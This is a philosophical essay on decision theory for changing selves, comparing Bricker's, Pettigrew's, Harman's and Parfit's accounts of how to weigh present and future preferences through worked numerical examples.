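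Bricker admits that his rule depends on comparing a person's wants across different possible lives. He thinks these comparisons are no more doubtful than comparisons between one person's wants at different ages, since someone can change as much within a life as between one possible life and another. This is a fair reply to anyone who already averages a person's aims over time, but it won't persuade someone who doubts both kinds of comparison.

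### Why measuring each self isn't enough

The standard way of measuring utility, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses a person's attitude to risk. We choose one number for the outcome she values least and a higher one for the outcome she values most, say 0 and 10. If she thinks conservation work is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, it scores 6. Pettigrew quotes the economist John Harsanyi's example of a man who must want an education very much, because he risks his life escaping from a despotic government to go to university.

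But the risk only shows how much he wants it compared with other things *he* wants. We could have used −100 and 100 instead of 0 and 10, and we can't tell from his choices which pair would put him on the same scale as somebody else. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising it, in 2015, for different selves of one person.

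Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that the problem often leaves people with no rational choice to make. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She will strongly prefer being a parent if she has one and being childless if she doesn't. She has to judge from some set of preferences, and Baumann sees no further standard for favouring one set over the other.

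Baumann argues that she can't just choose the life that would better satisfy her preferences as a whole, because how well a life satisfies them is relative to the range of options she has in view. He thinks measuring happiness instead doesn't help, because happiness is relative to the limits of her experience, her sophistication and her standards. Pettigrew is more optimistic. He considers five ways to construct a common scale and rejects four, but he thinks the fifth works.

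### Imagining being each self

Harsanyi himself proposed that we compare people by imagining being them. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her friend Ben in one situation or her friend Camille in another, and she could also consider gambles between such positions. When she compares two situations for Ben, her ranking has to agree with his preferences, and likewise for Camille.

The woman considering marriage could try this with her possible later selves. Suppose she scores being married with a wife's aims at 4 and being married with a single woman's aims at 8. If she thinks being single with a single woman's aims is exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the first and a one-quarter chance of the second, then being single with those aims scores 5.

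Pettigrew doubts that people can compare their possible later selves accurately in the cases that matter. He isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child had lost their job. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people can't empathise with such a different future self.

Even perfect empathy might not be enough to compare later selves. The philosopher with the Wyoming offer could imagine both lives vividly and still say that he would rather be a grumpy taxi driver than a man who loves rodeos. He would then be ranking the two lives by his present aims rather than by how satisfied each later self would be. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend preferences of this kind against the charge that they make no sense, but conclude that they aren't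 a promising way to compare people's well-being.

### Giving every self the same best and worst

The zero-one rule sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person as a series of selves with conflicting interests and adjusts each self's utilities based on the best and worst alternatives in a set.

The matched rule would lose most of its usefulness if that set contained only the chooser's two options. Every later self who had a preference would then score one option at 1 and the other at 0. The philosopher would score his own life at 1 whether he went to Wyoming or stayed in New York, and the woman would score hers at 0 whether she married or not, so both cases would end in ties. The slavery pill would also end in a tie, because the slave and the free man each prefer the life they have, and the matched rule would permit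 slavery after all.

If the set is everything a person can imagine, her scores depend on her imagination. Pettigrew describes Michael, who keeps imagining worse ways for a life to go. Each new worst case scores 0 and pushes up everything above it, including his score for a lemon ice cream. The same could happen to the wife. Suppose the worst and best outcomes she can imagine are at 0 and 10 on our original scale, so her marriage scores 0.4 under the zero-one rule. Suppose also that the single woman has the same range, so her life scores 0.5. If the wife then imagines something at −10, her marriage rises to 14/20, or 0.7, and the matched rule favours marrying.

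Some people report being happier after seeing how bad things can get. Pettigrew mentions the finding that people who suffer a calamity often return to reporting much the same well-being as before. One explanation is that they now rate their lives against a worse worst case. Pettigrew replies that this would explain their reports, but he finds it much less plausible that imagining something terrible changes how much they value everything else.

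### Looking for something that hasn't changed

Another approach is to look for outcomes that both selves value equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed something similar for comparing moral theories. Two theories of rights may disagree about whether torturing ten people is worse than killing one, but agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. We could line up their scales at those outcomes. Perhaps Aneri likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and joining the police won't change how much she likes either. The two flavours would then give us the two fixed points we need to line up her two selves' scales.

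Pettigrew objects that how much Aneri values eating chocolate depends on what else she expects to be true when she eats it. Suppose eating chocolate adds 1 to the score of any life. Aneri now scores police work at 2 and conservation at 6, so if she thinks she is equally likely to choose either, eating chocolate has an expected score of (3 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5. Later, she is certain that she is a police officer and scores that life at 18, so eating chocolate scores 19, even though her taste for chocolate hasn't changed. Specifying the rest of her life doesn't make the scores equal, because every complete life includes a career, and her feelings about careers have changed.

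Aneri's selves share a taste for chocolate, and the gap between a life with chocolate and an otherwise identical life with vanilla stays the same across them. This gives them a common unit. For different people, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that even a common unit may not exist if their preferences differ too much, for example if there is some situation from which no change would be an improvement for everyone.

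But a common unit isn't enough for the matched rule when the choice determines which selves there will be, as the third row of the first table shows. The wife's scores of 4 and 6 have the same gap as scores of 6 and 8, but lead to opposite advice. A common unit would be enough if the same selves judged both options, because moving the zero of one self's scale would then change both totals equally.

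### Measuring a change against a gap

Pettigrew proposes what he calls the matching intervals solution. Aneri compares the change over time in how much she values one life to the difference between how much she values two lives at a single time.

Suppose that, before choosing between her two job offers, Aneri scores police work at 2, conservation at 6 and running a national park at 18. After becoming a police officer, she might judge that her valuation of police work has risen by the gap she used to see between police work and running a national park, which was 16, so police work now scores 18. She might also judge that her valuation of conservation has fallen by the gap she used to see between the two job offers, which was 4, so conservation now scores 2. These two judgements fix the unit and the zero of her later scale.

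With this method, Aneri never has to judge the absolute strength of a want by introspection. The method can also link two possible later selves, even though neither can remember being the other. The wife and the single woman would both remember being the woman who was choosing between their lives, and each could compare her own wants with that woman's.

A sceptic like Baumann could object that "my valuation of police work has risen by this much" is already a comparison between two selves. Pettigrew doesn't derive that comparison from anything simpler. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to be able to make it, and they often do, as when they say they care about football less than they used to. But the judgement depends on memory, which some changes would also distort. A convert may look back on his old enthusiasms as shallow, however strong they were. And Aneri has to choose before the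 change happens, so she can't rely on memory and must predict what the officer would say.

### Becoming easier to please

Even with a perfect common scale, an agent could follow the matched rule by lowering her standards. Bricker accepts this in principle. He writes that his rule can be stated as either "Make the world conform to your preferences!" or "Make your preferences conform to the world!"

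Baumann, citing the philosopher Jon Elster, calls preferences *adaptive* when what a person wants changes to fit what she thinks she can get. We may be suspicious of such preferences in a prisoner who has stopped wanting to travel, because he had no real alternative. But that reason doesn't apply to someone who takes Bricker's complacency pill, which makes him content with whatever happens, because he has every alternative open to him. If we ignored every want that had adapted to circumstances, we would also have to ignore the Wyoming philosopher's taste for rodeos.

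Suppose, as before, that the man would score the drugged life at 15 once he had taken the pill, and that without the pill he would score it at −20 and his ordinary life at 10. If he chooses at the start of his life, the drugged life scores higher, 15 to 10. If he chooses later, the aims he already has count against it. If w is the weight of his contented years, the drugged life scores −20(1 − w) + 15w, which is more than 10 only if w is above 6/7. If he will live to eighty-four and every year counts equally, he would have to take the pill before he was twelve.

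A stronger pill needs less help from the weights:

| His score for the drugged life after taking the pill | Weight his contented years need |
|---|---|
| 15 | more than 86% |
| 100 | more than 25% |
| 580 | more than 5% |

Bricker's Analysis 0, which lets every possible self score every life, rules out taking this pill. The contented man scores both lives equally, so only the scores of the man who refused the pill affect the result. But Analysis 0 wouldn't rule out a pill that also made people prefer having taken it.

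Suppose such a man would score drugged lives at 15 and ordinary life at 5, and the pill comes in four colours with identical effects. There are then four possible drugged selves, each of whom approves of all four drugged lives. Each drugged life totals 4 × 15 − 20 = 40, and ordinary life totals 4 × 5 + 10 = 30. With only one colour, ordinary life would have scored higher, 15 to −5. The number of colours surely shouldn't matter. Bricker notes in passing that adding scores across possible lives raises many problems about how to count them.

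If taking the pill amounts to suicide, as Bricker prefers to say, the matched rule would recommend it only to someone whose every possible future was so bleak that he would prefer not to exist. If identity comes in degrees, one simple way to account for this is to count each contented year as a fraction of an ordinary year. If, halfway through his life, the man takes the pill that would bring him to 100, taking it wins only if each contented year counts for more than a third of an ordinary one.

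However, the philosopher who moves to Wyoming also changes a great deal, and Bricker wants to call the move prudent. Giving later years less weight helps the case against taking the pill, but it also weakens the case for moving to Wyoming.

### Less weight for less similar selves

Pettigrew reaches a similar proposal without claiming that anybody dies. He begins with what he calls the Stoic objection to giving all of a person's selves equal weight. In his example, an activist with one past, one present and one future self can either make her society less oppressive or learn to like it as it is. Suppose that her past and present selves score the oppressive society at 2, and that all three selves score the improved one at 4. With equal weights, she should give up activism if she could come to score the oppressive society above 8, because at 8 its average, (2 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3, equals the improved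 society's average of 4. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable.

Giving no weight to selves with morally impermissible values wouldn't deal with milder cases, such as someone who sells out for an easier life, so Pettigrew gives a self less weight the further its values are from the chooser's present ones. Only values that bear on the decision count towards this distance. How much a later self would like George Eliot to be prime minister doesn't matter, because the chooser is certain it won't happen.

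Pettigrew finds support in the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. A person can normally release someone from a promise made to him, so if the husband can't, this must be because in some ethically important sense he isn't the man she made the promise to. Pettigrew takes this to show that shared values are part of what connects a person's selves.

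These weights also depend on the common scale. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), which is about altruism, points out that it is meaningless to say that someone gives more weight to one person's utility than to another's, because choosing different numbers for either of them could reverse the comparison. The same applies to the weights of Aneri's selves. She should join the police only if her later self there gets more than a quarter of the weight, but doubling that self's scale, so that she scored police work at 36, would lower the threshold to 4/34, or about 12%. It would also change the distance between her present and later values.

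### Do the weights block the pill?

Pettigrew claims his proposal can handle later selves with extreme wants. His example is Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to keep the money. If his retired self wanted the money badly enough, that want could outweigh everything else. But the proposal gives the retired self less weight the more extreme the want is, and Pettigrew thinks the lower weight offsets the stronger want, so Fernando still commits himself.

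Whether they balance depends on how quickly the weight falls. The pill that brings the man to 100 raises his score for the drugged life by 120. He should take it only if his contented self gets a weight above 25%, so at 20% he should refuse. A pill that brings him to 460 raises the score by 480, four times as much, so the weight only has to exceed 6.25%. If quadrupling the distance merely halves the weight to 10%, he should take this pill. To rule out every such pill, the weight must eventually fall at least in proportion to the distance, and Pettigrew's general principle doesn't guarantee that.

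Pettigrew's weights work better for a slow-acting pill than Bricker's appeal to identity does. The man's final values are equally far from his present ones whether he changes gradually or suddenly, so they get the same low weight.

He could still get there by taking a series of small doses, deciding on each separately. Suppose he scores his present life at 10. He would score life after one dose at 7 now, but at 15 once he had taken it. One dose is worth taking if his later self gets more than 3/8 of the weight, and a self so close to his present one might well get that much. He then scores his life at 15 and faces the same choice again, with every number 5 higher. After ten doses, he scores his life at 60, although by his original aims each dose has lowered the score by 3 points, to −20 in all. Had he considered all ten doses together at the start, his final self would also have needed more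 than 3/8 of the weight. But that self is far more distant, so he could reasonably have refused the whole course while accepting every dose in it.

This happens because each new present self measures distance from his own values. Pettigrew acknowledges that changing weights can lead someone to reverse his preferences, and so make a series of choices that leaves him worse off at some times and better off at none. He denies that this makes a person irrational. The only principled way he sees to keep the weights fixed is to make them all equal, which would bring back the Stoic objection.

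### When the change is welcome

The numbers for a single dose are 7 now and 15 later, against 10 without it. Those for Wyoming are 1 now and 9 later, against 4 in New York. Each is 6 less than the matching number for the dose, so choosing Wyoming also requires more than 3/8 of the weight to be on his later self. If the weights depend only on distance, we can't use them to refuse the dose and still recommend Wyoming.

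Giving less weight to a later self who differs more from the present one can also count against a change that the person wants. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks that joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, and he knows that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Suppose he scores a life with more of Gail's company at 4 now and would score it at 8 later, while he scores his life as it is at 5 both now and later. He should see more of her only if his later self gets more than a quarter of the weight. The more like Gail he would become, the less weight his later self gets, even though he wants to change in that way.

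One solution might be to measure a later self's distance from the values Giang would like to have, instead of those he has. Giang's later self would then get more weight for being like Gail. The complacent man would still get little weight, unless the chooser had wanted to become complacent.

That wouldn't help someone who doesn't yet want to improve. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses Fernando's case. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. If she must commit now, Pettigrew's reasoning favours the portraits, because her generous self is more distant. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give that self more weight because its values are morally better.

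Pettigrew's theory can allow this, since it strictly requires only that the weights add up to one. But Burri takes that flexibility as a reason to doubt how much the theory can help someone decide. Fernanda could choose the portraits because her present self is closer, or the charity because her later self is better, and the formula would support either choice. If she sets the weights by moral worth, she is also no longer judging her life only by what she wants from it.

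## Does knowing you will be glad of a choice justify it?

When making a decision, people are more likely to ask whether they'll be glad of it afterwards than to assign weights to their later selves. Someone who can't decide between going for a run and watching a film might reason that if she runs, she'll be glad she did, and so decide to run.

Pettigrew distinguishes two versions of this inference. The "may" version starts from the premise that if she runs, she will afterwards prefer having run to having watched the film, and it concludes only that running is permissible. The "must" version concludes that she has to run. It also needs the premise that if she watches the film, she won't afterwards prefer having done so, because she might otherwise be just as glad of that choice.

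If U covers only the aims she has afterwards, the premises are:

- U_run(run) > U_run(film), for both versions.
- U_film(film) ≤ U_film(run), for the "must" version only.

Except when there are ties, these are the single-standard rule's tests applied only to her later aims. The "may" version requires that running pass, and the "must" version also requires that the film fail. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not she feels cheerful about it.

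### From a free evening to a deaf baby

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening of her own. She could work on her article or go to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. That looks like good reasoning, but the same inference looks much worse in some of her other cases:

- The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would let him hear and learn to speak. If they don't, he'll probably grow up happy, with a character and friendships that his deafness has shaped. They'll love him as he is and be glad they left him deaf.
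- A pregnant woman is considering an abortion. If she has the child, she'll love him and be glad she did.
- A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She would be a better-prepared mother if she waited, but she'll love any child she has now.
- Someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves. It would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value the change.

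Harman sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence. If a drug would make someone happy with terrible choices, her future happiness is no reason to take the drug. But it is reasonable for a mother to be glad that her child exists.

In the three cases about children, the agent will be glad whatever she does. If gladness showed what she *should* do, she should both have the child and not have it. The "may" version avoids this contradiction, but Harman thinks it still fails for the fourteen-year-old. The girl's life would go so much better if she waited that conceiving now isn't even a reasonable option, and she can see this.

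### What love makes reasonable

Harman suggests that the inference is tempting because we assume a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if a person reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer something later, and that she won't be a worse judge by then, she should prefer it now. (Strictly, it applies only to someone who already expects to make the choice, since otherwise she can't predict that she'll have the preference.)

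The argument that future gladness justifies a choice is modeled on a principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, you will reasonably believe something, then arguably you should believe it now. You can treat your later self as an expert because beliefs always aim at the truth. Harman argues that preferences have no such constant aim, because the people we love change and we come to love different people.

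The woman who had a child at fourteen may admit that her life would have been better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers her life with this child, and Harman finds that preference "utterly reasonable." But when she was deciding, there was no child to love, so she had no such reason to prefer conceiving. Similarly, Stevie's parents can't yet love the particular adult he would become without the implant, though they already love him as a baby.

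Some deaf adults argue against giving any baby a cochlear implant. They think everyone should be glad that nobody cured them as babies, and infer that everyone should have wanted them to stay deaf at the time. Harman rejects the inference because deafness hadn't yet shaped them when they were babies. We can value these adults as they are and still choose implants for other children.

She also assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, disagrees, and thinks that Stevie's parents might be right to refuse the implant, though not simply because they'll be glad. Even if Howard is right, Reflection for Desires is false as long as the parents aren't *required* to want their son to stay deaf.

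Love may not be the only explanation for this change of attitude. The abstract of Kieran Setiya's *The Ethics of Existence* (2014, on PhilArchive) instead attributes it to the moral impact of a person's existence. That would also explain why the fourteen-year-old can't adopt her later attitude when she chooses, since the child doesn't exist yet.

The recruit's gladness doesn't depend on loving anybody new. Harman extends her account to this case by arguing that what it is reasonable for someone to want changes with her character and history. One could object that Reflection for Desires might still hold where neither love nor character changes. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted one. That seems too quick, since she explains the principle's failure by pointing to changes that don't occur in every case.

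### When gladness is good evidence

In the original example, Harman thinks that working on the article is better, which explains both why she should do it and why she'll be glad she did. Her future gladness is therefore evidence that she should work, though it doesn't make working right. She thinks this is typical, so the inference is often good but not conclusive.

Expecting to be glad of a choice is not good evidence for making it if the chooser knows that her gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. If she doesn't know that her gladness would come from one of these sources, she may reach a false conclusion without reasoning badly.

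Choosing whatever would make the chooser *most* glad doesn't help. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a happy career but is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. Yet she would be gladder of her choice if she did, because she would then find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence.

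These cases don't refute the "must" version, because none involves someone who would be glad of one option and sorry about the other. Harman leaves that version open. A counterexample would have to involve someone who reasonably regrets an act that was both right and best, because of what she calls a reasonable aversion. She considers torture, but doubts that she could reasonably regret enduring it if that was necessary to save her child.

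A simpler explanation of the inference's flaw is that a preference that exists only because of an act can't justify that act. But this principle would rule out far more than the inference. It would also rule out the matched rule's reason for recommending Wyoming, which is the satisfaction the philosopher will have only if he goes.

Howard discusses a similar objection from John Rawls, about a psychiatrist whose treatment would lead a patient to endorse both a new belief and the treatment itself. Rawls thinks her later endorsement is irrelevant to whether the treatment is justified. Howard replies that all our values have causes, including our upbringing, and that what matters is whether the patient can defend her new values independently or the treatment simply implanted her approval.

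### Two faults and two pairs of books

Pettigrew says the inference fails because of two faults, which he illustrates with choices between books. He gives only the order of the scores, so the numbers here are made up to match that order.

In his first example, the reader strongly prefers a romance to a spy thriller, but he'll get caught up in whichever he reads.

| | Romance | Thriller |
|---|---|---|
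| Now | 7 | 3 |
| After reading the romance | 9 | 2 |
| After reading the thriller | 2 | 9 |

He will be glad of either book, so the "may" version permits both, but it doesn't take into account what he wants now. If his present and later aims get equal weight, the matched rule scores the romance at (7 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8 and the thriller at (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6. The romance scores higher because he prefers it now and would be equally satisfied with either book later.

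The reader in the second example is indifferent between a bleak book and a light one. The bleak book will lower his spirits, but he would then think even less of the light one.

| | Bleak book | Light book |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 |
| After reading the bleak book | 2 | 1 |
| After reading the light book | 4 | 8 |

Again he'll be glad of either book. The inference that he may read the bleak one relies on comparing 2 with 1, the scores he would give the bleak and light books after reading the bleak one. Pettigrew thinks he should compare 2 with 8, the scores he would give each book after reading it. If his present and later aims get equal weight, the bleak book scores 3.5 and the light one 6.5. He should read the light book unless his present aims get all the weight, in which case the two tie.

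The single-standard rule avoids the first fault if it counts present aims, but it also compares scores from the same row, which is why it permitted the slavery pill.

### Deborah's choice

Pettigrew applies this diagnosis to Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and so will the risk, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Whichever child she has, she'll probably love that child so much that she'll be glad of her choice.

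She now strongly prefers to wait. Suppose she scores waiting at 7 and conceiving now at 1, and will score whichever she does at 9. This has the same structure as the romance and the thriller. If w is the weight on her present aims, then:

- Waiting scores 7w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 2w.
- Conceiving now scores w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w.

Waiting scores 6w higher than conceiving now, so she should wait if her present aims get any weight. If they get none, the options tie and she may conceive now. Pettigrew would give her present aims more weight in the life where she conceives now, because her later values there are further from her present ones. That would increase the difference in favor of waiting.

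This result depends on her scoring the two lives equally afterwards. A mother whose child is at risk might love that child more fiercely, much as Mary's love would be stronger than her satisfaction with a prudent choice. That needn't change the result. If it only made the alternative seem more terrible, it would lower a score that the matched rule never uses. But it might also raise her score for the life she has:

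| Her later score for having conceived now | Conceiving now scores higher if her present aims get |
|---|---|
| 9 | no weight that would do it |
| 10 | less than about 14% |
| 12 | less than about 33% |
| 15 | less than 50% |

Suppose she chooses at thirty, expects to live to eighty, and will form the bond within a year. If only present and future years count, and count equally, her present aims get 2% of the weight. Conceiving now would then win with a later score of 9.2. If her past years also count, and she has always held her present view, the later score would have to be above about 12.8.

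Giving less weight to more distant selves makes this less likely. But Burri, in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, criticises the freedom to choose these weights. That freedom also lets Deborah give her present aims no weight, and she could then conceive now even with the original scores.

The verdict also depends on what Deborah wants now. Suppose she were impatient and now scored conceiving at once at 7 and waiting at 6. With equal later scores, any positive weight on her present aims would favour conceiving now. Yet the cancer risk seems to be the main reason to wait, and her impatience doesn't reduce that risk. Harman's approach handles this better because it depends on what would be best in the ways an agent *should* care about when she chooses. But it requires a standard of what matters that doesn't come from Deborah's own aims, and a rule based only on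 lifetime aims can't supply one.

### Should she go for the run?

Harman and Pettigrew agree that Deborah should wait, but they disagree about everyday choices, such as whether to go for a run or watch a film. Pettigrew calls the inference from later gladness "always deeply mistaken," even in these cases. He says we need two more premises to reach the right conclusion. The first is that the runner doesn't prefer the film now or, if she does, that her later gladness will last long enough to outweigh that preference. The second is that she will score the run higher after running than she would score the film after watching it.

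In many ordinary cases, though, that last condition follows from her being glad. If the choice doesn't change her later aims, she gives the film the same score whether she watches it or not. Suppose that tomorrow she will score the run 8 and the film 5 either way. The comparison is then 8 against 5 whether we use both of her scores after running, or her score for the run after running and her score for the film after watching it. If she now scores the run 4 and the film 7 because she is tired, running still has the higher weighted score as long as her present aims get less than half the weight. So Pettigrew is right that the inference isn't valid, but "always deeply mistaken" is too strong for a choice that doesn't change her later aims.

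Howard thinks that even here the runner relies on an unstated comparison. If the alternative to working on an article is seeing an old friend, she may be glad of either choice, and her gladness doesn't show which is better. This can happen without any change in her character or in whom she loves. Howard accepts something close to the "must" version instead. If you would reasonably be glad to have sung at a karaoke night and would reasonably regret not singing, that is a good enough reason to sing. If you would be glad either way, you have to decide on other grounds.

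The matched rule doesn't always support this version either. In the earlier choice between stories, the reader would be glad to have read about the large group and sorry to have read about the two friends, but Pettigrew's formula still picks the story about the two friends.

The Army Reserves case shows a deeper disagreement between the matched rule and Harman's view. Suppose the recruit scores army life at 3 now but would score it at 9 after joining, and would score her present life at 6 at both times. Under the matched rule, she should join if her later aims get more than half the weight, and her later satisfaction helps to make joining the right choice. Harman treats future gladness only as evidence about what the recruit should do, and it isn't good evidence in this case because it would come from a change in the recruit's character.

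## Would it be better to judge only by what the agent wants now?

The present-aim rule ignores the recruit's later liking for army life and considers only what she wants now, so under this rule she shouldn't join. If U_now stands for her aims when she chooses, act a is right when U_now(a) is at least as great as U_now(b), where b is the alternative. She has those aims before she acts, so neither act can change what she wanted at that moment.

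The earlier cases therefore get definite answers, and they are the opposite of those the matched rule gives when it counts only later aims:

| Choice | Present scores | Present-aim rule | Matched rule, later aims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage or single life | 9 and 5 | Marry | Stay single |
| Writing the novel or not | 7 and 4 | Write it | Don't write it |
| Wyoming or New York | 1 and 4 | Stay in New York | Go to Wyoming |
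| Complacency pill or ordinary life | −20 and 10 | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
| Army or present life | 3 and 6 | Don't join | Join |

The present-aim rule doesn't require the agent to predict her own choice. It also doesn't require a common scale for different selves, because both scores in each row come from one person at one time.

### When deciding changes the aims

If the agent decides first and acts later, her decision may change her aims before she acts. Suppose the woman considering marriage gets engaged, and planning the wedding is enough to give her a wife's stricter standards. Under the present-aim rule, she should now call off the wedding. But once she decides to stay single, her standards relax and she prefers marriage again, so under the same rule she should marry after all.

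This is again a self-frustrating case, except that her plans change her aims before she carries them out. A self-reinforcing case can arise in the same way. If the philosopher starts to like rodeos as soon as he accepts the Wyoming job, he will want to move there by the time he has to leave.

If the woman used the aims she had before she got engaged, she would be marrying to satisfy wants she no longer has, which the present-aim rule was supposed to avoid. The problem doesn't arise if she decides and acts at the same moment, for example by signing a contract. Even during a long engagement, the present-aim rule gives her one answer at a time, whereas under the single-standard rule both options were wrong at once.

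### Parfit's three versions

The best-known defence of judging by present aims comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He presents the Present-aim Theory as a rival to the view that a person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. It has three versions:

- On the instrumental version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires.
- On the deliberative version, what matters is what she would want when she acts if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.
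- On the critical version, some desires are irrational and provide no good reason to act, and others may be rationally required.

A desire for something only as a means to an end doesn't count separately. If a man wants to join a library only to meet a librarian, and a friend introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire left. Several weaker desires can together outweigh the strongest one.

The first two versions give no grounds for criticising a desire that survives clear thinking. Under them, if someone with a doomsday machine thought clearly and still preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, it would be rational for him to use the machine. Parfit supports the critical version, which gives grounds for rejecting that preference.

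It can also criticise some kinds of indifference to the future. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it, so more facts wouldn't help. A critical theorist can still say that the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

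### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden helped to name the self-reinforcing and self-frustrating cases. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, explains that on Hedden's more general view of rationality, every basic requirement concerns how a person's attitudes fit together at one moment. On this view, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

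One motive for this view is that rationality should guide a person from her own perspective. If she has forgotten the plans she made yesterday, she can't use advice to keep to them, but she can follow advice to keep to the plans she now believes she made.

This doesn't by itself establish the present-aim rule. She could be required to give weight now to the wants she now expects to have later, and that requirement would still concern only one moment. Hedden's comparison with other people is a stronger challenge to lifetime rules. If she needn't give any weight to a stranger's wants unless she cares about the stranger, it is harder to explain why she must give weight to her own later wants.

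A common objection is that someone can be rational at each moment and still behave foolishly over time. In one of Doody's examples, a game-show contestant has two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one box and then chooses which box to keep. She prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there, but then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without it. She could have had the skiing holiday and the voucher.

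Suppose her preference in the second round will always be strong enough to outweigh $50. Let p be the chance that she will come to prefer skiing. She keeps the voucher with probability 1 − p if she puts it with the beach holiday, and p if she puts it with the skiing. The first choice was therefore rational if p was at most a half. Her later preference matters because it helps her predict what she will do, even if she has no wish to satisfy it for its own sake.

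Doody suggests that the chooser's behaviour looks irrational because she could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, and people want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. If a die had determined which holiday was in which box, she could have lost the voucher in the same way without seeming irrational. So the apparent requirement to be consistent over time may come from something she wants now. An isolated creature without that desire would seem foolish too, but Doody doesn't think we should fully trust our intuitions about such creatures.

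### The Russian nobleman binds his later self

Someone who follows the present-aim rule may have good reason to work against his later self. Parfit's Russian nobleman is a young socialist whose document gives his estates to the peasants, but he expects to want them back later. Suppose he scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0 when he is young, and will reverse those scores when he is older. Signing the document lowers the total score by 1 point under either set of aims, and so does cancelling it.

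| Outcome | His score when young | His score when older |
|---|---|---|
| He never signs | 0 | 10 |
| He signs and the document stands | 9 | −1 |
| He signs and later cancels | −2 | 8 |

If he can cancel the document himself, he will, because by then he will prefer 8 to −1. He would have done better by both sets of aims if he had never signed. A young man who foresees this won't sign unless he can make the document binding, so he needs his wife's promise not to cancel it. Under the present-aim rule, he should then sign, by 9 to 0, and years later he should try to change her mind.

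Under a rule that combined his aims, he should sign only if his young self got more than 55% of the weight. If he expects to be a socialist for ten years and a contented landowner for forty, and every year counts equally, the rule implies that he should keep the land. This seems to be a misunderstanding of his ideals, because he wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he remains a socialist.

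But the present-aim rule would equally support a young miser who expected to become generous and locked up his money so that he couldn't give it away later. The instrumental version provides no grounds for objecting to this. A defender of the critical version could object by claiming that people are rationally required to care about the needs of others, but Parfit leaves open whether they are.

The nobleman might also say that his older self will be mistaken about what is valuable. Pettigrew considers a theory on which all changes in values are changes in belief about objective value. His example is Effie, who is twenty and thinks an army career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she scores it at 5. At thirty she will be 90% confident in one of those two values, and will score the career at 8.2 or 1.8. Those later scores also average 5, so her present aims already take account of what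 she may come to think. The nobleman's present aims don't, because he knows which way his views will move and hasn't moved with them. He must either trust his older self's judgement and change his mind now, or explain why his present judgement is better. Pettigrew rejects the theory because he finds such strong objectivism about value implausible.

Binding oneself is also a common way to deal with temptation. Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. He would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour. He knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay. He can refuse to log on, or install an app that logs him off after five minutes.

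He could instead make a plan and stick to it, as defenders of "resolute choice" recommend. Pettigrew objects that a young person could then make a plan for her whole life and never be free to act on a new want. The present-aim rule avoids this because it gives past aims no authority. But people who follow it may have to spend time and money restraining themselves, or escaping restraints they imposed earlier.

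### Wanting to have different wants

A person can also have present aims about what she will want later. Pettigrew calls one version of this approach the Utility of Utility Solution and associates it with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The chooser asks which wants she would most like to have and picks the option that would give her those wants. Under this rule, Giang should spend time with Gail, because he would like to value frivolity more. Pettigrew accepts this answer but rejects the solution as a general one, for two reasons.

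A person's wants about their own wants may also change. Someone without children may be glad that he doesn't want any, and later, as a parent, be glad that he does. If he asks which of those attitudes he would prefer to have, his answer can change too.

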